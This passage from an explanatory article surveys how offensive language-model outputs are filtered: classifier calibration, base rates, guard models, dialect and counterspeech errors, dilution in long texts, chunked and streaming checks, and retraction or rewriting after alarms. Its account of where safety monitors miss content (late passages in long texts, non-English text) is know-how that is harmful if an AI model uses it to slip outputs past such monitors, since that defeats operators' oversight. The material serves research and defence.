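The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. With T at 9, a score of 0.99 drops to 0.62. The correction makes the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't change how the texts rank, so it doesn't improve the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

Human review is more useful when a model is less confident about the texts it gets wrong. Hu calculated what would happen if people reviewed the half of the texts on which each model was least confident. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the error rate on the other half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all the texts. For OLMo 2 7B, an openly published research model, it was still 25%, compared with 32%, because the model was confident in many of its mistakes. Human review is also too slow for most live chat, so it works better for stored conversations.

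### When offensive outputs are rare

A classifier's precision falls as offensive text becomes rarer, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is offensive, and the filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million outputs, it catches 900 of the 1,000 offensive ones and wrongly flags 9,990 acceptable ones. Only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged outputs are offensive.

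Catching every offensive output would raise the share of flagged outputs that are actually offensive only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

A second check on the flagged outputs can also help. If it had the same recall and false positive rate as the first, and its mistakes were independent, 89% of the outputs that both checks flagged would be offensive, but overall recall would fall to 81%. Real classifiers often make mistakes on the same texts, so the gain in precision would be smaller. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a system of this kind for biology and self-harm, in which small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out texts on the subject and a slower reasoning model reviews them. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power.

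The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does when it flags an output. If it regenerates the output, a false positive rate of 1% adds about 1% to the computation, and most users will never notice. If it locks users out of their accounts, the same filter would wrongly lock out about eleven people for each one it rightly caught.

### The Perspective API and its closure

Google's Jigsaw unit launched the Perspective API in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 supported languages and separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and other attributes. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

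According to Hartmann and colleagues, a toxicity score of 0.8 does not reliably mean either that eight in ten readers would object or that the text is very toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, which is far from the mix in real text. Annotators were also told to label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, whereas the published definition requires both.

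Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding that the API scored only the first 501 characters of an input, a limit missing from its documentation. If the limit applied when the LTLA steering method was tested on 1,000-token outputs, the scores covered only about the first tenth of each text.

Jigsaw will end service for the Perspective API after 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). After that, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs with it, so new steering methods can't be compared fairly with old ones on Perspective scores. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets as a fixed reference. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with clearly recorded versions.

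### Guard models that write a verdict

A guard model is an ordinary language model that developers have further trained to judge conversations. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, reads a conversation and writes either "safe" or "unsafe", with a code for the kind of harm if it is unsafe. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score. A guard model has the general knowledge of the original model, and it can read a response together with the user's request.

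Qwen3Guard labels texts as safe, unsafe or "controversial", the last for texts on which reasonable policies differ. Few training texts had the "controversial" label, so the Qwen Team added it to more of them. They split the data in two and trained two models on each half, one that tended to flag borderline texts and one that tended to pass them. Each pair then labelled the other half, and texts that the two models labelled differently became "controversial". The operator can choose a strict setting, which treats these texts as unsafe, or a loose one, which treats them as safe.

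Guard models tend to wrongly flag fewer harmless texts than general-purpose models of similar size. In Hu's tests, the general-purpose models flagged 33% of them on average, and all four guards flagged less than that. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, largely because its policy covers only four kinds of harm.

The general-purpose models varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless texts, while OLMo missed 54% of harmful ones. These are small models from 2024, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini did much better, flagging 9.7% of harmless texts and missing 19.4% of harmful ones. Hu also swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt. For Gemma and OLMo, this reversed the balance between false alarms and misses in four of six tests, so an operator using a general model as a filter should test the prompt's exact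 wording.

### Classifiers that read the operator's policy

Changing what a trained classifier flags usually means labelling new examples and retraining it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoids this by taking a policy as input along with the text. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict. The operator of a cooking app could add the sentence "Allow 'darn' when it refers to mending" to the policy and use the new rule immediately.

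Such models don't yet apply complex policies reliably. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard-120b judged a text correctly under all of several policies 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. Accuracy on each policy must be considerably higher, because a single wrong judgment makes the whole answer count as wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

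*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name exactly the rules that a conversation broke, using 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of about 20 rules. When the rules were independent, the best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded 54.0% of the time. The figure dropped to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. An operator who only needs to know whether to block a text has an easier task, but these results are a reason to keep policies short and avoid exceptions.

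Reasoning models also give the operator less control over the threshold. Ovalle and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% or 10% of safe responses, then measured recall on Reflection's own benchmark, Iris Safety Evaluations (ISE). GLM-5.3-Flash is a general-purpose reasoning model, and Shieldstral is a small classifier from Mistral that reads a policy and classifies text without reasoning first.

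| Classifier | Recall at 5% false positives | Recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 66.3% | 78.1% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 65.7% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.3% | 87.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 35.4% | 67.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 31.0% | 63.7% |

A reasoning model usually gives one answer nearly all the probability by the time it writes its verdict. Its scores bunch near 0 and 1, so a stricter threshold discards many correct flags along with the false ones. That explains the sharp drops between the two columns for GLM and gpt-oss-safeguard. Iris's lead is less certain, because Reflection wrote both the policy and the test. The other models in the table received that policy only in their prompts, except Qwen3Guard, which has its own built-in policy and didn't receive Reflection's.

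### Why scores change with the policy behind the labels

F1 measures how well a classifier agrees with the people or models that labelled the test. The table shows Qwen Team's results for Qwen3Guard 8B when only the treatment of "controversial" texts changes.

| Benchmark | What the classifier judges | F1, strict | F1, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Prompts | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompts | 68.8 | 81.3 |
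| ToxicChat | Prompts | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| SafeRLHF | Responses | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| XSTest | Responses | 92.1 | 93.7 |

When classifying prompts, the strict setting does much better on Aegis, whose labels follow a strict policy, and much worse on the more permissive OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat. The gaps are smaller for responses. The Qwen Team suggests that policies differ more over prompts because some developers block any risky request, while others allow such requests and rely on the model to answer safely.

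Qwen Team report that Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, but they chose the better setting for each benchmark. An operator has to pick one setting in advance, and with either one the average would be about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard with no such choice. The choice matters less on responses, where Qwen3Guard averages 83.6 with the strict setting throughout, ahead of 79.9 for WildGuard, the best of the older guards.

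To test how labels affect classifiers' scores, Ovalle and colleagues had two language models recheck ten public test sets against Iris's policy, then removed every item whose original label both models rejected. This removed 16% of the responses, mostly ones originally labelled harmful. Iris's average F1 on responses rose from 0.82 to 0.93, and that of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b rose from 0.74 to 0.88. Part of the increase was inevitable, since the procedure also removes texts that are hard for language models to classify. Shieldstral scored higher than Iris before the filtering (0.85 to 0.82) but lower after it (0.90 to 0.93).

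Small differences in F1 between leading guards therefore mean little. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports averages between 82.8 and 84.9 for four of them. F1 can also hide differences that users would notice. In *Exstill* (2026), Polyglot-DC2-Guard came within one point of Qwen3Guard 4B on all four overall F1 measures but wrongly flagged 9.8% of harmless test items, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate.

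### Mistakes in ordinary use

A person who argues against a hateful claim often has to repeat it. Philosophers call this mentioning words rather than using them, and a classifier that misses the distinction will flag the argument along with the claim. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this on hateful statements paired with experts' replies. The Perspective API's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% and missed 20%. The margins of error are mostly between five and nine points, so only the larger differences are reliable. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

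Reclaimed slurs cause a similar problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined how classifiers treat three of them. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of two at high rates. When it flagged a text, it nearly always categorized it as hate, whether human annotators had judged the use reclaimed or derogatory.

Dialect bias can enter through the labels. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators of several widely used datasets had rated tweets with features of African American English as more toxic than others. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect, which suggests that some of the original labels came from misreading. Hartmann and colleagues report that later studies found the same pattern in the Perspective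 API, but that outsiders can't determine the cause because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were. Most of the recent guard tests, including Hu's, don't report errors by dialect, so it is unclear how much newer classifiers have improved.

Classifiers also still miss some hate expressed in ordinary words. OLMo passed "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", one of Hu's test items from the ToxiGen dataset, though Gemma flagged it. Conversely, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B wrongly flagged a sentence by someone who had found it hard but freeing to come out to their parents. Computer scientists have proved that, under some general definitions, no filter can judge the meaning of every possible text correctly, but current classifiers fail on sentences far simpler than the ones in those proofs.

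Classifiers can be much less accurate in languages other than English. On a set of translated responses, the Qwen Team found that WildGuard's F1 dropped from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic. Qwen3Guard 8B, whose training data covered many languages, scored 78.4 in English and 77.2 in Arabic with the strict setting. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive word that the Perspective API scored at 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. Developers have tested Iris only on English.

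Some classifier errors are debatable because people disagree about what is offensive. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments they rated. Even when they all considered a comment toxic, they differed over whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. A classifier trained on majority votes learns the majority's view, and its score doesn't directly measure how many people would disagree.

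### Regenerating what the classifier rejects

Fiction is difficult to filter because a good story may need a quarrel or a villain. But a filter can tolerate many false alarms if the system can simply write another sentence. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested this with fan fiction. A language model was given three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, in which no character was allowed to be injured. Like offensive language, injury depends on meaning and has no fixed list of words.

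The researchers trained a classifier on more than 160,000 examples labelled by people, including some written to fool earlier versions. They set a very low threshold, rejecting any sentence that scored above about 0.002. In a test set of about 100,000 story continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

By these figures, the share of continuations that describe an injury falls from about 1 in 41 before filtering to about 1 in 37,000 among those that pass the filter. The second rate is a rough estimate based on two missed injuries, and the true rate could easily be three times as high. The result applies to ordinary story writing, not to deliberate attacks, because people who set out to find failures still found them.

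Filtering reduced quality very little. When people compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered one 49.4% of the time, counting a tie as half, where 50% would mean no loss. The system rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences it generated, so it wrote 2 to 2.5 sentences for each one it kept. That is practical for single sentences, but discarding a whole story over one rejected sentence would take far more computation.

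The method also depends on another good continuation being available. A character in a story can nearly always do something harmless next, but a reply that explains why a word is a slur may have to contain that word. Each new attempt is then likely to trigger the same false alarm.

### Overblocking and underblocking

When a filter overblocks (rejects acceptable text), the user loses an answer or a story. The users most affected are often those who write in African American English, mention being gay or argue against hatred. When a filter underblocks (lets offensive text through), the reader sees the offensive text, and it may also harm people who never used the system, such as the group that a hateful passage attacks. Some groups suffer from both errors, so a stricter threshold reduces one harm to them but increases the other.

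Hu combines the two errors into an average cost per text:

cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of texts that are offensive, and λ is how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. With no filter, every offensive text gets through, so the average harm per text, measured in false alarms, is π × λ. For the earlier filter, with 90% recall, a 1% false positive rate and 1 offensive output in 1,000, filtering is worthwhile only if λ is above about 11. The operator of a children's app would probably consider one obscene reply worse than eleven unnecessary refusals, but the operator of a writing tool for adult novelists might not.

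Hu found that when at most 5% of texts were harmful, OLMo had the lowest weighted error rate of the models compared. OLMo raises few false alarms but misses more than half of harmful texts. Hu did not compare the models with using no filter. If 5% of texts are harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo's error rate is 12%, while the error rate with no filter is 5%. If 1 text in 1,000 is harmful, OLMo is better than no filter only if a miss is more than about 210 times as bad as a false alarm.

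The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, but wrongly blocking a joke matters less than wrongly blocking an answer about a medical symptom. An operator can allow for this by setting different thresholds for different kinds of content, or by regenerating doubtful outputs and blocking only the clearest cases. The formula also uses averages, so a filter that scores well overall may still produce most of its false alarms for one group of users.

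## Checking long outputs in pieces and as they are written

Developers train and test guard models mostly on short texts. A guard that catches "You're as much use as a cold kettle" in a two-line reply may miss the same sentence in a ten-page story, because so much harmless text surrounds it. Researchers call this drop in recall "dilution". An operator can counter it by checking a long text in pieces. Checking the text as the model writes it can also stop offensive content before the reader has seen much of it. Both approaches replace one check with many, and each extra check could raise a false alarm.

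### Dilution

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured dilution by planting short samples in long harmless texts. The samples came from existing benchmarks and were already labelled safe or unsafe. They surrounded each sample with Wikipedia passages until the text reached a set length, from 256 to 32,768 words, and ran 13 guard models on the results. Two of the models have both a strict and a loose setting, so there are 15 sets of results. The table gives the share of unsafe texts caught.

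| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 73% | 61% | 44% | 31% | 23% |

Average recall fell by 50 percentage points, but the drop varied widely between guards. gpt-oss-safeguard lost 15 points, while WildGuard lost almost all of its recall. Part of WildGuard's drop came from replies that the test program couldn't interpret, which the researchers counted as wrong. These made up about 40% of its replies on the longest texts. Dilution also starts well before book length. At 1,024 words, or about two pages, Llama Guard 3 had already lost more than 40% of its recall.

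The guards' average miss rate roughly doubles, from 27% at 256 words to 56% at 4,096, so risk grows faster with length than it would at a fixed miss rate. If the chance of an offence is low and constant throughout a text, a text 16 times as long is about 16 times as likely to contain one. The chance that an offence gets past an average guard therefore rises about 33-fold.

To test whether length alone makes a text harder to judge, Chen and colleagues repeated each unsafe sample until it filled the whole text, which kept the length but removed the harmless filler. Recall fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% in the matching test with filler. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution by harmless filler. The rest may come from texts that exceed the length a guard can handle well.

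The researchers then looked inside six of the guards for the cause. A language model draws on earlier tokens through attention, which gives each token a weight. The weights add up to one, so any weight given to an added token leaves less for the others. As the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention on the unsafe sample at the verdict fell by a factor of three to five. The guards' preference for answering "unsafe" over "safe" weakened as this share fell. In the control with repeated samples, the attention share did not fall.

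That is only a correlation, so Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment. In texts of about 8,000 words or more, they hid everything except the unsafe passage from the guards, and recall rose from 48% to 70%. When they instead hid the passage and kept an equal amount of random filler, the guards flagged only 24% of the texts. The improvement therefore came from isolating the unsafe passage, not from shortening the text alone.

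These long texts are synthetic, with each sample planted among unrelated Wikipedia passages. In a real story, an insult usually follows a quarrel, which might make it easier for a guard to detect. Filler on the same subject as the sample raised recall by only two to four points. The researchers also replaced the Wikipedia passages with real chats, program code and Chinese text, and recall still fell by 33 to 41 points. Dilution therefore occurs with several kinds of filler, but its size in naturally written stories is still unknown.

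Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found the same effect with hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. They gave three small general-purpose models numbered lists of sentences, mostly from social media, and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, recall and precision fell. The models still estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly accurately, but they often picked the wrong ones.

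Explicit offences were easier to find than implicit ones, and offences near the beginning of the list were generally easier to find than those near the end. Chen and colleagues likewise found that guards caught an unsafe passage in a response most often when it came first. A guard is therefore more likely to miss an insult on the last page of a story than the same insult on the first page.

### Judging a text in chunks

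A simple remedy is to cut the text into chunks, run the guard on each one, and flag the whole text if the guard flags any chunk. In a chunk of 128 words, an insult takes up about as large a share of the text as it would in a short reply, so the guard should catch it about as often.

False alarms accumulate when a guard checks a text in chunks. Suppose the guard wrongly flags 1% of acceptable chunks and its errors are independent. By the at-least-once formula, it wrongly flags 1 − 0.99ᴺ of acceptable texts with N chunks, which is 8% for eight chunks, 47% for 64 and 99% for 512. To keep the rate at 1% for texts of 64 chunks, the guard could wrongly flag only about one acceptable chunk in 6,400. Raising the threshold for flagging that far would let more offences through.

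Very small chunks make the problem worse. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also had their models judge sentences one at a time. On comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, the most accurate model, Qwen2.5 7B, caught 94% of the toxic ones but wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one sentence in about three out of four acceptable ten-sentence texts.

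Chen and colleagues tested chunking on six guards. Their system first checks the whole text. If the guard judges it safe, the system may check it again in chunks, whose size depends on the text's length and on whether it is a prompt or a response. Average F1 on the long texts rose from 65 to 82. The guards most affected by dilution improved most. Llama Guard 3 rose from 50 to 77, while PolyGuard rose only from 81 to 83. With the extra checks, the system processed 1.4 times as many tokens for the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many for the longest.

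The false positive rate also rose, from 17% to 29%, which the gain in F1 does not show. More than half of the test texts were unsafe, but if only one long output in 100 were offensive, at most about 3% of the outputs flagged at the higher rate would be offensive.

The measured false alarm rate grew much more slowly than it would have if errors were independent. The table shows the share of safe texts that the six guards wrongly flagged when checking chunks of up to 512 words. The last column shows the rate expected if errors were independent, calculated from the measured rate for one chunk.

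| Chunks | Measured | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% |
| 8 | 22% | 71% |
| 32 | 30% | 99% |
| 64 | 35% | more than 99.9% |

Much of this gap comes from how the researchers built the texts. They screened the Wikipedia passages with several guards and discarded any that a guard flagged. Most of the risk of a false alarm therefore came from the single planted sample, and the benchmarks include harmless samples that closely resemble harmful ones. The measured rates rise about as they would if each added chunk of screened filler had a 0.4% chance of causing a false alarm. A chatbot's story hasn't been screened this way, so its false alarms could accumulate faster.

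False alarms on ordinary writing also tend to cluster. A guard may wrongly flag chapter after chapter of a war novel and never flag a cookbook. As with offences, clustering means that fewer texts are affected, but a war novelist would run into false alarms constantly.

Chunking also removes context. A lesson might quote an insult at the end of one chunk and explain in the next why it is rude, so a guard that checks only the first chunk gets the insult without the explanation. "You must be so proud" on page eight can be a sneer because of something on page two, which the chunk from page eight doesn't include. Overlapping chunks can keep together an offensive passage that a boundary would otherwise split, but they can't connect passages six pages apart. An operator could use chunks to find suspicious passages and then have a slower model judge each one with the surrounding pages.

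Chen and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't split the text. They identified the parts of each guard's attention mechanism that focus most on unsafe passages, and sharpened them to give the filler less weight. Average F1 rose from 65 to 76, while the false positive rate rose only from 17% to 22%. This method gains less than chunking but produces fewer false alarms. It requires access to the guard's internals, which customers of commercial moderation services don't have.

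### Delay or exposure

If a guard can check only finished text, the system must either withhold the text until the check is done or show it unchecked. At 50 tokens a second, withholding a 2,000-token story makes the user wait at least 40 seconds. If the system shows the text immediately, the user may read an insult in the period before the guard has checked it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls this period an exposure window.

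A streaming check is a compromise. The system can hold back only the last 40 tokens, for example, which delays the text by 0.8 seconds at the same speed. If the check detects offensive content within those 40 tokens, the reader never sees it.

An ordinary guard model is poorly suited to checking a response as it is written, partly because it rereads all the earlier text at each check. The Qwen Team simulated a system that sends the whole response so far to a guard after every 32 tokens. A 3,200-token response would need 100 checks covering 32 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 161,600 tokens, about 50 times its length. A guard built for streaming keeps its internal state between tokens and processes each new token once, so its running time grows nearly in proportion to the response's length.

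A guard trained only on complete texts also misjudges incomplete ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B to judge complete responses, and it passed 93% of the benign ones. When they ran the same kind of classifier after every token, it passed only 63%. Its training data had included no unfinished text, and each new token gave it another chance to raise a false alarm. Streaming thus has the same weakness as chunking, because the classifier judges a thousand-token text a thousand times.

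### Labelling the moment a text becomes offensive

Labels for whole responses aren't enough to train a streaming guard, because they don't show which parts of a response should trigger it. If every token in an insulting reply were labeled offensive, the guard would learn to flag harmless words like "You're".

For Qwen3Guard-Stream, the version of Qwen3Guard that checks text as it arrives, the Qwen Team looked for the first token at which each unsafe response became unsafe. They cut the response after each token and had several language models write continuations. A token met the first condition if the guard for finished texts judged at least 85% of the completed responses unsafe or controversial. Because a harmless opening to a harmful answer may also lead to harm nearly every time, the team added a second condition: a large language model that read only the text so far had to judge it already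 unsafe. The first token to meet both conditions and all later tokens received the response's label, and all earlier ones counted as safe.

In use, Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm only after it has flagged two tokens in a row. If it wrongly flagged one token in 1,000 and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one token in 63% of acceptable texts of 1,000 tokens, but two in a row in only about 0.1%. The real benefit of requiring two flags must be much smaller, because the model classifies neighbouring tokens from almost the same text and is likely to get both wrong together.

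The guard that judges unfinished text was slightly less accurate than the one that reads finished texts, with an average F1 about two points lower. To measure delay, the Qwen Team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. The guard first raised an alarm within that sentence in about 86% of them. Informal chains of reasoning were harder, and the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens (roughly a paragraph) in only about 67% of cases.

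Checking every token doesn't remove dilution either. The guard judges each token using all the text before it, so 30 harmless pages can make it less likely to flag an insult on page 31. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Stream's recall at its strict setting fell from 85% on the shortest texts to 18% on the longest. Most of those texts were prompts, which this guard judges only once, at the end, so its recall may fall less on long responses.

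### Counting harmful words

Li and colleagues used a less laborious method to label tokens for their Streaming Content Monitor. They collected about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses, and had a language model decide which sentences in the harmful responses were harmful. Within those sentences, a program labelled as harmful the words that carry most of the meaning, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and left out words such as "of" and "the". In "You're as much use as a cold kettle", "cold" and "kettle" would count as harmful. They acknowledge that this rule can't capture every nuance, but the monitor reads each word in context, so it doesn't have to learn to flag "kettle" in a recipe.

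The monitor stops the response once it has marked k tokens as harmful, and the operator chooses k. Increasing k from 1 to 10 raised precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues recommend a small k for children's apps and a larger one for customer service, where needless interruptions are a bigger problem.

On average, the monitor stopped a harmful response after processing 18% of it. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within their first tenth and more than 80% within the first 30%. The largest version passed 98% of benign responses and caught 97% of harmful ones, about as good as the best classifiers that processed the complete text first.

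The 18% depends heavily on the kind of text in the dataset. About 99% of the harmful responses answered harmful prompts, and the harmful words were spread fairly evenly throughout. A monitor with access to the prompt can stop early when the harm runs through the whole answer. A friendly story that turns abusive many pages in has no such early signs. The harmful responses also averaged only about 400 words, so 18% of one is about 75 words.

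A fixed k is also unsuitable for long texts. Suppose the monitor wrongly marks one token in 1,000 and its errors are independent. If it stops a text after ten marks (k = 10), it would almost never stop an acceptable 500-token reply. But an acceptable 10,000-token story would get ten wrong marks on average, and the monitor would stop it more than half the time. Counting marks only within the last few hundred tokens would avoid this, although it might miss mild abuse that builds up slowly.

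### Predicting the rest of the response

StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues developed, estimates how harmful the finished response is likely to be. Some steering methods look ahead in a similar way, but StreamGuard is a separate model that reads only text, so it doesn't need the writing model's probabilities.

For a prefix in the training data, four language models each write four continuations, and a guard model gives each completed response a harm score s between 0 and 1. The training target for the prefix is the average:

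target = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

Suppose the guard scores every insult 1 and everything else 0. If four of the 16 continuations of "You're as much" are insults, the target is 0.25. If 14 of the 16 for "You're as much use as a" are insults, the target is 0.875, and StreamGuard should raise an alarm before the insult is complete. Qwen3Guard-Stream would label the same prefix safe, because it isn't yet an insult. Generating continuations takes a lot of compute, so in longer responses the researchers computed targets for most of the early tokens and only some of the later ones.

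Kavumba and colleagues compared the two guards on the Qwen Team's 813 unsafe responses. A stop counted as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The last row gives false positives on a separate set of harmless responses that share much of their wording with harmful requests.

| Result | StreamGuard 8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
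| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False positives | 4.5% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the responses and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64, with almost the same rate of false alarms on the difficult harmless set, so prediction seems to help somewhat. However, unless the system holds some text back, the reader may see nearly all of the first unsafe sentence before a stop that still counts as on time.

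The benchmark also provides little evidence about long outputs. In 91% of the responses, the first sentence is already unsafe, so the guard had to read acceptable text before the offence in only about 73 cases. A guard could do well here and still miss an insult several pages into an output. Predictions may also be harder in a story, where the same quarrel could end in abuse or reconciliation.

Developers can partly control how cautious the guard is by changing its training target. When Kavumba and colleagues used the highest of the 16 harm scores instead of the average, a single bad continuation was enough to make a prefix look dangerous. On-time stops rose to 95.1% and misses fell to 3.8%, but false positives on the difficult harmless responses rose to 6.8%.

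Speed is less of an obstacle. The streaming guards in these tests took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds for each decision, while Llama 3 8B needed about 10 milliseconds to write a token. Larger models write more slowly, which leaves more time for the check.

### A cheap check on every token

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures for streaming classifiers on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for dangerous information about chemical weapons, not for swearing or insults. After each token, its output classifier estimates how likely the full response is to be harmful, and the system stops the response if the estimate passes a threshold.

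The system can't undo a stop, so a brief spike in the estimate matters as much as a lasting one. Sharma and colleagues consider two training methods, one of which therefore uses the highest estimate so far instead of the latest. The whole system, which also screens prompts, increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more refusal in every 260 queries.

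Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation needed by checking in two stages. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of numbers from the writing model's hidden states, scores every token. The writing model already computes those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. A separate classifier examines the conversation only when the probe's score passes a threshold, and the final score combines both scores. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to this second stage.

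The probe has to avoid false alarms on thousands of tokens without learning to distrust harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd token can't condemn a text. They then weight the training error at each position t by

wₜ = e^(zₜ) / (sum of e^(z) over all positions)

where zₜ is the averaged score. Suppose a harmful response has scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. The weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the training hardly penalises the probe for treating the first two positions as harmless. In a harmless response, a score of 3 would get the same heavy weight, and the probe would learn to avoid such confident false alarms.

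The new system needed only 3.5% as much extra computation as Anthropic's previous one. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. That figure includes justified refusals, so the rate of wrongful ones can't be higher. A filter for insults or sexual content would probably flag more, because those subjects come up far more often in ordinary conversation than chemical weapons do. The two-stage design should still suit long outputs, since the first check needs little computation and can examine every token, while the second needs more but runs only on the suspicious parts.

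### After an alarm

The simplest response when a filter flags the text is to cut it off. This prevents further harm, but if the filter flags page nine of a story by mistake, the user never sees the ending. Anything the user has already seen also stays on the screen.

A system that shows text before judging it may therefore need to retract some of it. Li and colleagues point out that the harmful text has already reached the user by the time the system withdraws it. Retraction can still keep the text out of the saved conversation, so that anyone who opens it later won't see it. But retraction makes false alarms especially annoying, because the user sees an acceptable answer disappear.

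If the text is still in a buffer, the system can rewrite it before anyone sees it. The Qwen Team tested this with Qwen3Guard-Stream and CARE, an existing method. The system held back 40 tokens. After an alarm, it deleted the unsafe text and asked the writing model to reflect on the problem and try again, up to five times. On a test set of mostly harmful requests, the share of responses that a large language model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7% when the writing model answered directly, and from 43.8% to 72.0% when it reasoned first. Quality ratings also rose.

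The rewriting made users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens without reasoning and 101 with it, or one to two seconds at 50 tokens a second. The average wait should be much shorter in ordinary use, where most responses never set off an alarm. False alarms also do less harm than when a response is cut off or retracted, since the user loses only a short passage and gets a replacement.

If the story makes an offence almost inevitable, retrying gives the guard more chances to miss one. If every draft of the next sentence is an insult and the guard misses 10% of insults, there is a 47% chance that it passes at least one of six drafts (the first and five retries). Prompting the writing model to change course, as CARE does, reduces this risk because the new drafts are less likely to be insults. Going back further than the last 40 tokens might also help, but the system would then have to retract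 text that the user had already read.

Some text becomes offensive only when a later sentence turns an earlier compliment into a sneer. A short buffer can't catch these cases, so an operator may want to check the complete text as well. Checking a ten-page story in chunks also shows roughly where the problem is, so the system can replace one paragraph and leave the rest in place.
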